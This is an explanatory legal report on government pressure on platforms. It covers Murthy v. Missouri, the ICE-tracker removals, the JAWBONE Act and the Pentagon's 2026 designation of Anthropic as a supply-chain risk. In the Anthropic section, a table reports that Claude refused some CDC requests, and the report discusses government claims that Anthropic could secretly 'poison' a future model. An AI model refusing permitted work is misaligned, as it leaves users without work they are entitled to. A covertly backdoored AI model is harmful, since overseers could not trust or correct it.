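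The remaining question was whether officials were likely to cause future restrictions. They had been in intense contact with Facebook in 2021, but had little contact with it by August 2022, when Hines sued. The CDC had stopped meeting with platforms that March. Facebook was still sending the White House monthly reports on popular vaccine posts, but in June it had asked whether it should continue. Barrett saw no sign of continuing pressure, so she considered it speculative to blame officials for Facebook's future actions.

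Hines also had a problem with redressability. If Facebook had adopted a rule in 2021 because the White House demanded it, and was still applying that rule to Hines, her injury would be traceable to the White House. But Facebook was not a party to the case, so an injunction against officials who had already stopped pressing it would leave it free to keep the rule. Facebook continued to restrict Hines's vaccine posts in the spring of 2023, as the White House was winding down its pandemic response.

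Backpage had sought a notice from Sheriff Dart to the card companies, a remedy that can remove the fear left by an old threat. The injunction in *Murthy* only barred officials from applying new pressure.

### The right to listen

The plaintiffs also sued as readers who had lost access to other people's posts. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over anyone's removal, as long as they claimed an interest in that person's speech.

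The Court has recognised a right to receive information, but only for listeners with a concrete connection to the speaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), it let professors challenge the denial of a visa to a speaker they had invited to a conference. In a 1976 case, it let prescription drug consumers challenge a ban on advertising drug prices. The individual plaintiffs in *Murthy* said they needed uncensored social media for their work, but they did not identify any removal that had harmed them as readers.

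Missouri and Louisiana said they had a sovereign interest in hearing from their citizens. They too named no speaker or topic they had been unable to follow, and the Court does not let states sue the federal government on their citizens' behalf.

### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the case was much simpler because the Court had to decide the free-speech question if any plaintiff had standing. He therefore considered only Hines, Facebook, and officials at the White House and the Surgeon General's office.

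He traced the pressure month by month. In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" on vaccine misinformation. His colleague Andy Slavitt wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Flaherty complained that Facebook had only demoted a video he wanted removed, and added that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection".

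Officials also applied pressure in public. In May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and mentioned in the same answer that the president supported "a robust anti-trust program". In July Biden said platforms were "killing people". Days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing the platforms' protection under Section 230.

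Facebook tightened its rules in May and again in August. Alito quoted an internal message, written after Biden's remark, that recommended looking for ways to appear responsive because of "the bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration". One of those larger issues was a dispute with the European Union over transfers of personal data to the United States, which Facebook needed the White House to resolve. The officials therefore had power over Facebook partly because of a matter unrelated to vaccines.

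On traceability, Alito relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Court let states challenge a census citizenship question because it would predictably discourage some households from responding. New York did not have to identify those households. Alito argued that Hines likewise needed to show only that the pressure would predictably lead Facebook to restrict posts like hers. Facebook was still restricting her when she sued, under rules it had changed to satisfy the White House.

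He also thought it "silly to assume" that the threats had lost their force because officials had stopped repeating them. In his view, an injunction needed only to reduce Hines's risk to some extent to satisfy redressability.

Alito would also have held that Hines was likely to win. He reasoned that the officials had enormous power over Facebook, that their messages read like orders, and that Facebook's apologetic replies showed it felt it had to yield. He rejected the government's argument that the officials had merely used the president's "bully pulpit", because private emails and phone calls are not speeches to the public. He warned that officials who read the decision together with *Vullo* would conclude that a sophisticated enough campaign of coercion may succeed.

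Barrett answered that Hines had never claimed several of the links Alito drew for her. The evidence in the census case was also clearer, because the trial court had found that the question lowered response rates, whereas Facebook had restricted Hines before the White House became involved.

Facebook's own messages support Alito's argument, making it hard to believe that the company would have adopted the same rules in August 2021 without pressure from the White House. But he offered much less evidence that a court order against the officials two years later would have changed how Facebook treated Hines.

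### Whether the ruling leaves victims without a remedy

FIRE, a free-speech group, told a Senate committee that *Murthy* exposed a "severe information disparity". Users whose posts disappear cannot know whether an official was involved, and the government and platforms usually prefer not to tell them. FIRE has drafted a model law that would require the government to disclose, with limited exceptions, what federal agencies say to social media companies about content on their platforms.

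Secrecy was only part of the problem in *Murthy*. The plaintiffs had a record of more than 26,000 pages and still could not connect the officials to most of the removals. Disclosure would help future plaintiffs make that connection, but if the pressure has already ended, a court has little to prohibit. Damages would be the natural remedy for a past wrong, but plaintiffs can rarely get them from federal officials.

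The opposite view is that the Court rightly refused to supervise ordinary contact between officials and companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory* emphasised that Barrett had looked for support for Doughty's most sensational findings and found none. Much of the contact was unremarkable. In early 2020 Facebook asked the CDC for reliable information to post, and platforms often asked the agency whether particular claims were true. Under Doughty's order, a CDC scientist who politely encouraged Facebook to remove a false claim about vaccines might have been in contempt of court.

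This second view fits the evidence in *Murthy* better. The lower courts had not established which removals the officials caused, and their injunction covered far more people and conduct than the plaintiffs' injuries justified. But the same reasoning protects an official who threatened a platform and stopped before anyone sued, and the Court suggested no other remedy for that situation.

### The 2026 consent decree

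The lawsuit continued after the plaintiffs lost their injunction. In November 2024 Doughty allowed them to seek more evidence of standing. He paused the evidence-gathering the following February, after President Trump had returned to office and signed an executive order accusing the Biden administration of censorship. Two of the plaintiffs then took jobs in the federal government, Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in the health department.

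The remaining plaintiffs settled. The parties signed the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* on 23 March 2026, and Doughty accepted it that Wednesday, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Its main terms are narrow:

- **Officials:** The injunction binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years. It does not bind the White House or the FBI.
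- **Platforms:** It covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, but no cloud providers.
- **Speech:** It protects only posts by Hines, Hoft, Kheriaty, and the officials and agencies of the two states acting in their official capacities.
- **Conduct:** The three agencies may not threaten a platform with punishment to make it suppress those posts, or dictate its moderation decisions. They may still supply information and say that a post is wrong.

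Before going back to court over a violation, a plaintiff must give the agency at least 15 business days to correct it. Doughty can then order the agency to retract the offending statement and declare it void, but he can do nothing more. Even so, after a retraction the platform would know it could ignore the threat, which is close to what Backpage had wanted from Dart.

The government admitted nothing in the settlement, and no court found that it had violated anyone's rights. The Missouri Attorney General nevertheless announced that the federal government "cannot pressure" the five platforms to remove content. This greatly overstates the injunction, which restrains three agencies and protects a few plaintiffs. Her office also said that the decree "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration. DiResta (2026) pointed out in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees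 Do—and Don’t—Establish* that this passage of the decree only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations.

DiResta, a Georgetown researcher and a sharp critic of these lawsuits, argues that by the time the government settled, it wanted to lose. The Trump administration shared the plaintiffs' view of its predecessor and had no reason to dispute their account. The decree is therefore poor evidence of what happened in 2021, but it binds the three agencies until 2036, including under later administrations.

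### Later suits over the same events

Kennedy and Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines, had better evidence than Hines that officials had singled them out, because both were among the 12 accounts the White House had wanted removed. Doughty held that they had standing, but a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel disagreed in *Missouri v. Biden* (2024). The group was still banned from Facebook and YouTube, but it had cited no government action after 2021, and an injunction against officials would not require either platform to lift its ban.

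In January 2025, the Fifth Circuit judges withdrew that opinion in *Missouri v. Biden* (2025) and asked Doughty to consider whether the change of administration had made the case moot. They noted the irony that Trump had nominated Kennedy to run the health department, one of the defendants. The withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent, but it shows how strictly the judges read *Murthy*. The Justice Department (2026) settled this case in the same week as the main one.

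Plaintiffs seeking damages have found traceability easier to establish because they don't have to predict future harm. Goldman (2025), in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, describes a December ruling by a magistrate judge in Texas in *Dressen v. Flaherty*. The judge found no standing for an injunction because the plaintiffs described no recent pressure, but he held that most of them could seek damages from Surgeon General Vivek Murthy. He also found standing against Flaherty and Slavitt because posts had disappeared around the time the two men pressed the platforms. Claims against three senior officials failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that those officials had ever contacted a platform about moderation.

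The judge still recommended dismissing the whole case, because a Texas court lacked jurisdiction over the officials personally. His ruling was subject to review by a district judge. Goldman thought the judge had confused correlation with causation. That criticism is fair, because the platforms were removing many posts for their own reasons. Goldman also objected that the judge had treated Trump's executive order as proof that officials were unlikely to pressure platforms again.

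Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter who criticised the COVID-19 vaccines, came closer than any *Murthy* plaintiff to linking an official to a removal. According to *Settlements-as-Spin* (DiResta, 2026), Twitter's records show that White House officials asked the company in April 2021 why it had not removed him. Twitter answered that he had broken no rule, and it did not ban him until late August. Shortly before the ban, Scott Gottlieb, a Pfizer board member and former head of the Food and Drug Administration, complained to Twitter about one of Berenson's tweets. The White House may therefore have wanted the ban without causing it. Berenson told a Senate committee that Twitter later admitted his tweets should not have led to his suspension. Twitter reinstated him in 2022.

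A federal judge in New York dismissed Berenson's claims against the federal officials in 2025 without having to decide who had caused the ban. According to the ruling, which Goldman quotes, the court could not issue an injunction against Flaherty and Murthy because they had become private citizens. The court also ruled out damages and found that he had not shown a substantial risk of future injury.

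Berenson appealed, and in May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement. DiResta reports that the government paid him $150,000 and admitted no liability. He got the money because the administration agreed with him, and a plaintiff suing officials now in power could not expect the same treatment. That plaintiff would have one advantage over Berenson, since a court can still issue an injunction against officials who remain in office. In 2026, a judge ruled against Attorney General Pamela Bondi in a dispute over immigration-enforcement trackers.

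## Immigration-enforcement trackers and the JAWBONE bill

In October 2025 Apple and Facebook removed several online tools that people used to share sightings and videos of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. Attorney General Pamela Bondi publicly took credit. Her statements helped two of the tools' creators show that officials had caused the removals, a connection most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not show in their case. A federal judge ruled for the creators in April 2026. That June, two senators introduced the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue federal officials for damages over this kind of pressure.

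### What Apple and Facebook removed

Kassandra Rosado started the Facebook group "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025. It stayed small until ICE began an enforcement surge in Chicago that September, then grew to nearly 100,000 members, according to FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*. FIRE represents Rosado and Mark Hodges's company, Kreisau Group, which released an app called Eyes Up in August 2025. The app shows videos of ICE operations on a map after Hodges and his moderators have approved each one.

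Apple acted first, removing ICEBlock, another iPhone app for sharing information about ICE activity. On 2 October Bondi told Fox News Digital that "we reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. Apple removed Eyes Up and a third app, Red Dot, at about the same time. It told Kreisau that "law enforcement" had supplied "information" that Eyes Up broke a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", according to Goldman's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*. Apple had approved Eyes Up in August, knowing its purpose and the kind of videos it carried.

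Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, brought Rosado's group to officials' attention by tagging Bondi and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, in a post about it. Facebook disabled the group two days later, on 14 October. Bondi wrote that day that Facebook had acted "following outreach" from the Justice Department, and that people were using the group to "dox and target" agents. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address. Meta, which owns Facebook, said the group had broken its policy against coordinated harm.

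Facebook's moderators had previously removed only five of the group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, according to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). Facebook had told Rosado that such violations by members "don't hurt your group".

### Why these plaintiffs had standing

Rosado and Kreisau sued Bondi and Noem in federal court in Chicago on 11 February 2026. Judge Jorge Alonso granted them a preliminary injunction on 17 April. MediaPost covered the ruling in *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*.

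He found the removals traceable to the officials because Facebook and Apple had each reviewed the content and found that it met their requirements, both changed their positions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials then publicly took credit.

Rosado's group had operated for nine months before Facebook disabled it, and Bondi announced the removal of a large Chicago group the same day. Jill Hines, the strongest plaintiff in *Murthy*, could not have made the first of these points, because Facebook was already restricting her before the White House contacted it.

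Kreisau's link was less direct because Bondi's statement about Apple named ICEBlock, not Eyes Up. Apple supplied the missing evidence by telling Kreisau that law enforcement had been involved. If Apple had cited only the guideline, Kreisau would have had to rely on the timing and Bondi's remarks about ICEBlock.

Public boasting is useful evidence, but officials may gain politically by claiming credit for something a company would have done anyway, and they can get the details wrong. On 8 October Bondi said "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", although ICEBlock's developer says he abandoned his plans for an Android version. She may have meant similar apps. But her claims fitted the timing and Apple's own explanation, which made them much more convincing.

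Goldman asks whether the result would have been different if Bondi and Noem had only thanked the companies for their help. The plaintiffs could still have pointed to the companies' sudden changes of position, but they would have had a weaker case that officials had demanded anything. If the officials had said nothing, Rosado might never have learned that the Justice Department was involved.

### How Alonso found coercion

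Alonso wrote that the officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals. He also found that they had hinted at prosecution. After her remark about Apple and Google, Bondi had said the government would not "stop at just arresting the violent criminals". Noem had written that platforms "must be PROACTIVE" against doxxing and that "we will prosecute those who dox our agents". Alonso acknowledged that these might not be direct threats to the companies, but he called them "intimations of a threat". Citing *Bantam Books*, he held that such thinly veiled threats were enough to make the plaintiffs likely to win.

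That finding is easier to challenge than the one on causation. Noem spoke of prosecuting people who dox agents, which need not include the platforms they use. Bondi spoke about six days after Apple removed Eyes Up, so her remark could have influenced Facebook's decision but not Apple's. Noem posted after Facebook had acted. Still, both statements could have discouraged the companies from reversing the removals. A demand from the attorney general is also intimidating without any further threat, because she heads the department that prosecutes federal crimes.

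### The injunction and the settlement

The parties could not agree on the wording of an injunction, so Alonso based it on the Seventh Circuit's order in *Backpage*, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 5 May, bars the defendants and their staff from taking any "formal or informal" action to demand that Facebook suppress Rosado's group "or continue to suppress" it, or to pressure Facebook to do so. They also may not threaten Facebook with sanctions for reinstating the group. The same terms apply to Apple and Eyes Up.

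Government lawyers had seven days to email the order to Meta and Apple, including everyone at the companies whom officials had contacted about the removals. Backpage had sought a similar notice to the card companies.

Bondi and Noem had both left office before Alonso ruled, but the order also covered officers and employees acting for the defendants, and it required notice to the leadership of both departments. It protected only the Chicago group and Eyes Up, not ICEBlock or Red Dot. Alonso also could not make Facebook or Apple restore anything. Goldman thought the government had "already won" in practice by keeping two tools offline for months, perhaps indefinitely.

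In June the government asked Alonso to dismiss the case, and he refused on 4 August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, which runs to early October, lists no appeal. The government settled in November, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). As a trial court ruling, Alonso's opinion does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

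### The safety argument

Bondi and Noem defended the removals as protection for ICE agents. Someone who knows where agents are can confront or attack them, and someone with an agent's home address can threaten the agent's family. FIRE replied that courts have consistently protected speech about what officers do in public, from warnings about speed traps to videos of police at work. Goldman denied that the tools amounted to doxxing and called them a legitimate check on government power.

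Alonso found that the officials had probably used veiled threats to suppress protected speech, so he did not accept agents' safety as a reason to deny the injunction. The government could still prosecute someone who threatened an agent, or point out a dangerous post to Facebook without threatening the company. Bondi's department had instead gotten Facebook to remove an entire group.

The safety argument is also stronger for some tools than for others. An app that shows agents' current locations could help an attacker find them. Eyes Up is poorly suited to that because its moderators review videos before they appear.

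### The ICEBlock suit

ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, and his company, All U Chart, sued separately in Washington, D.C., in December 2025. The defendants include Bondi and the White House "border czar", Tom Homan. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in March, opens with Bondi's statement about Apple.

Aaron claims that Bondi coerced Apple and that officials retaliated against him by publicly threatening him with prosecution. Vamshidhar and Martire (2026), in *Aaron v. Bondi*, write that four officials warned him he was under investigation. He says the warnings led him to abandon the Android version, change his travel plans and switch to encrypted communications. The retaliation claim could therefore survive even if a judge decided that Apple had removed the app for its own reasons.

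In April the government argued in the *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring their coercion claim against the attorney general. Bondi's statement links her to ICEBlock more directly than to Eyes Up, but Aaron must still show that an order against officials would help him. The case was pending before Judge Dabney Friedrich in July, and Alonso's ruling does not bind her.

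### What the JAWBONE Act would change

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression (JAWBONE) Act on 11 June 2026. Senator Rand Paul had earlier proposed barring officials from even requesting or encouraging censorship, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). Cruz and Wyden's bill keeps the constitutional distinction between persuasion and coercion.

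As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would prohibit federal agencies, officers and employees from coercing or trying to coerce certain companies into taking a "content action". The companies covered are broadcasters and providers of interactive computer services or AI systems. A content action includes removing information, suspending the person who posted it, changing a moderation policy, or altering what an AI system generates.

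The bill would not have helped the plaintiffs in some earlier cases, because Dart and Vullo were not federal officials, and Visa, MasterCard and Lloyd's were not the kinds of company it names. It is also unclear whether "officer or employee of the United States" includes a member of Congress, such as the senator whose staff questioned Amazon about WikiLeaks.

#### Coercion

To "coerce" means to take a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threaten one or imply that one is possible. The bill lists eight factors for courts to consider. The first three are familiar from *Vullo*: the official's tone, authority over the company and references to adverse consequences. A court would also ask whether:

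- the message was private or public
- the official said that it had no legal force
- it contained facts that could help the company decide
- it was meant to help the company comply with existing law
- it led the company to act against its own policies

The last factor would have helped Rosado and Kreisau, since both platforms had previously approved their content. The definition is less clear about rewards. An offer to overlook a violation implies punishment if the company refuses, but an offer of a new government contract may not.

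#### Who could sue, and for what

The bill would let any "person aggrieved", including the company under pressure and the person whose speech it removed, sue the agency or the official. A state attorney general could sue on behalf of injured residents, which the Court did not let Missouri and Louisiana do in *Murthy*. Plaintiffs could win an injunction, compensatory damages and legal fees, but not punitive damages.

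Damages would fill the largest gap left by *Murthy*, and the bill sets no cap on them. A cloud customer that could recover at most a year's fees from its provider might therefore recover much more from the government. Someone who runs a free Facebook group may have little income to lose, so recovering legal fees could matter more to her.

The government would pay any judgment against an employee unless the employee had acted in a "willful and wanton manner". An official could not claim immunity by saying that she believed the speech was unprotected. The bill does not otherwise address qualified immunity, but a plaintiff could avoid that defence by suing the agency.

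*The JAWBONE Act* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page case for the bill, emphasises that a plaintiff could sue whether or not the pressure succeeded. The bill's wording allows this, but Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement of an injury. If Apple had ignored Bondi and kept Eyes Up in its store, Kreisau might have had no injury to sue over. Apple might have had a better claim, especially if it had spent money responding to the threat.

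A plaintiff who did lose something would still have to trace the loss to an official. The JAWBONE bill would make that easier by letting a judge allow 30 days of discovery, and possibly 30 more, when the government asks to dismiss a case. Discovery could uncover the calls and emails that plaintiffs rarely have when they sue.

#### Disclosure of official contacts

At least every 120 days, agencies would have to report their communications, including phone calls, with the named companies about expression on the companies' services. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would publish a searchable description of each communication and identify any request for a content action, even an implied one. It could withhold material exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Senior members of two congressional committees would get the full record at least once a year.

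Companies could also file complaints through the website, and the complaints would go to the agency's inspector general and to Congress within 15 days. Inspectors general would audit their agencies' reporting every two years.

This system would have shown Rosado that the Justice Department had contacted Facebook, though perhaps months after Facebook disabled her group. It would work less well against an official who wanted to hide a threat, because agencies would rely partly on employees to report their own calls. It would exclude classified information, communications about child sexual abuse material, and anything covered by the bill's exceptions.

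#### Exceptions

The bill has three exceptions, and the government would have to prove that one applied. The broadest covers lawful investigations and law enforcement that do not violate the First Amendment. Another covers action under a warrant. The third lets an agency give a company directions about the agency's own use of the company's service, so a department could tell its AI supplier how to configure a system the department had bought.

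### Would the bill cover a company that only rents computers?

A cloud provider would probably qualify as an interactive computer service. The bill borrows that term from Section 230, which covers a service that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Cloud companies provide this access, and Amazon invoked Section 230 against Parler. A provider that rented a whole data centre to one developer might argue that it did not serve "multiple users", though the developer's staff and customers would probably count as such.

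Renting out computers does not by itself make a company a provider of an AI system, but a plaintiff needs to show only that the company fits one of the three categories. It is harder to determine whether stopping the customer's workload would be a content action.

Suspending an "information content provider" from an interactive computer service counts. Section 230 defines such a provider as anyone at least partly responsible for creating or developing information provided online. The table shows how both definitions apply to four kinds of customer.

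| What the provider cuts off | Does the bill cover the provider? | Is the cutoff a content action? |
|---|---|---|
| A social network on rented servers | Probably | Probably, since the network's operator and users publish information |
| A finished model that answers users | Probably | Probably, if the developer is partly responsible for the answers |
| A training run | Probably | Uncertain, since the run itself publishes nothing |
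| A model that the cloud company hosts and sells | Yes, as a provider of an AI system | Probably, if the model's answers are protected expression |

The developer of an unfinished model could argue that the bill's wording covers its suspended workload if it already publishes a website or runs an older model. Either would make it an information content provider, and the bill does not expressly require the suspended workload to be the one that publishes information. The government could answer that the bill's stated purpose is to prevent censorship, and that Congress did not mean to protect every computing job of every company with a website. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

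The official's motive would matter less under the bill than it did in *Vullo*, where the NRA had to allege that Vullo meant to punish or suppress its speech. A plaintiff would have to show that the official sought a content action. An official who threatened a cloud provider because she thought a model was dangerous could therefore violate the law, unless an exception applied.

### The dispute over AI in the Senate

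Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected to this part of the bill. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that the exception for law enforcement would not apply because there are no federal standards for AI, so the employee could be sued, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

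Her example overstates what the bill prohibits, since an employee who only asks has not coerced anyone. But requests and coercion may be hard to tell apart in practice. The Energy Department has contracts and regulatory powers, and a worried company could read a threat of "unfavorable action" into an urgent request. Officials could reduce that risk by telling the company it is free to refuse, a statement the bill treats as relevant. Some officials might still decide it was safer not to call, even about a real danger.

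Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject Cantwell's amendment, which would have removed the disclosure portal and the references to communications with AI providers. The amendment would also have required a judge to find that any consent decree under the law was in the public interest, a useful check when an administration agrees with the people suing it.

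Civil-liberties and industry groups both support the bill. In *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Senate to pass it quickly and to leave officials free to persuade and inform. NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the bill's protection for AI developers as well as online platforms. Mike Masnick was more sceptical of the sponsors' motives. In Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), he called some of the premises "silly and nonsensical" but concluded that "the actual law is not bad".

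The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. It also adopted a substitute text that limits the law-enforcement exception to federal law, so federal officials could no longer invoke the exception to enforce state law. Cruz agreed to take up a related bill from Senator Eric Schmitt at the committee's next session. That bill would remove Section 230 protection from platforms that make content decisions because of government communications, with exceptions for legitimate law enforcement and national security. It would give platforms another reason to resist officials, but would also penalise companies that gave in to threats.

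After the committee vote, the JAWBONE Act still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. If it does not pass both before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

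## The Pentagon's attempt to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, announced that companies doing business with the US military could no longer do any business with Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic rents most of its computers from companies that also sell to the military, so it would have lost access to them if those companies had complied. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August it won in San Francisco, where government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban. In September it lost a related case in Washington.

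### Two limits on the use of Claude

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

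National security users had a special version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial product. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The Pentagon answered that it must decide what its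 AI tools could safely do, according to Judge Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

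On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

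### The posts and the formal designation

President Trump posted his response on Truth Social at 3:47 pm on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

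Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could not "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and he called the decision final.

Civilian agencies began to obey the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

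After the post, Michael wrote a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. The letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and had a much narrower legal effect than the post, because it excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. But it did not withdraw the ban on commercial activity. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

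### The government's reasons

Michael's memo contained the only analysis behind the designation. The table lists the memo's reasons, another that government lawyers emphasised later, and the evidence Lin found on each.

| Government's reason | Evidence in the court record |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it |
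| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data, or contain hidden biases | Deployed models do not change on their own, and the military and cloud providers test each new one |
| Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law did | The two limits had applied for two years without any recorded security concern |
| Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations | Michael was referring to a December 2025 meeting about calling Anthropic for exceptions to the two limits |
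| Anthropic grew "increasingly hostile" in the press during the talks | Anthropic and the Pentagon had both aired their views publicly |
| An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation | Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection |
| Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025 (added later) | The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem |

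The government soon dropped the most alarming of these reasons. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

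That worry has some basis, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works, and tests cannot cover every situation in which it will be used. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on distrust of the company, which the memo based largely on Anthropic's public statements.

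Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on different grounds. He argued that Lin gave "too little weight" to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander has good reason to want a supplier without such conditions, which justifies buying from another company but not forbidding a contractor to use Claude for non-military work.

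### What "any commercial activity" covered

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. All four also supply computing to AI developers, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, owns shares in it and sells its models. Read literally, Hegseth's sentence would have forced Amazon to give up either its military business or all three ties to Anthropic. Any chip maker that sells to the military would have faced the same choice.

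Anthropic would have struggled to replace the lost computers, and the ban left it no time to do so. Hegseth told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately, although he gave his own department up to six months to move away from Claude.

His instructions were also hard to reconcile with each other. Anthropic had to keep serving the military during the six months, but the military received Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms, which could not lawfully deal with Anthropic if the ban was valid. Anthropic made the related argument in its Washington case that the Pentagon was demanding Claude for itself while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

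Section 3252 gives the Secretary much less power than he claimed.

| Activity | Did Hegseth's post forbid it? | Does § 3252 let the Secretary forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds Claude into a weapons or intelligence system | Yes | Yes, if he makes the required findings |
| A contractor's staff use Claude for work unrelated to the military | Yes | No |
| Amazon rents Anthropic the computers on which it trains models | Yes | No |
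| Microsoft sells Claude to a hospital through its cloud | Yes | No |
| The Treasury uses Claude | No, but Trump's post did | No |

Contractors still had reason to obey the ban, because the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin pointed out that it could enforce the ban "by quietly declining" to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. At a March hearing, the Pentagon's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking the ban and said the department "will take action as needed". Sheriff Dart likewise had no authority over Visa and MasterCard when they complied with his letter about Backpage.

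Contractors also had to work out whether the ban was in force. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted that the post seemed to announce a final decision, but nothing indicated that the Pentagon had carried it out yet. Several law firms warned clients that military contractors might do best to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

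### What suppliers and customers did

The three largest cloud providers did not cut Anthropic off. In April 2026 all three still sold Claude, and Amazon increased its investment in the company. By then Lin had temporarily blocked the ban, which made these decisions safer. The providers also had strong commercial reasons to keep Anthropic. A small developer worth less to its provider than the provider's military contracts could not have counted on the same treatment.

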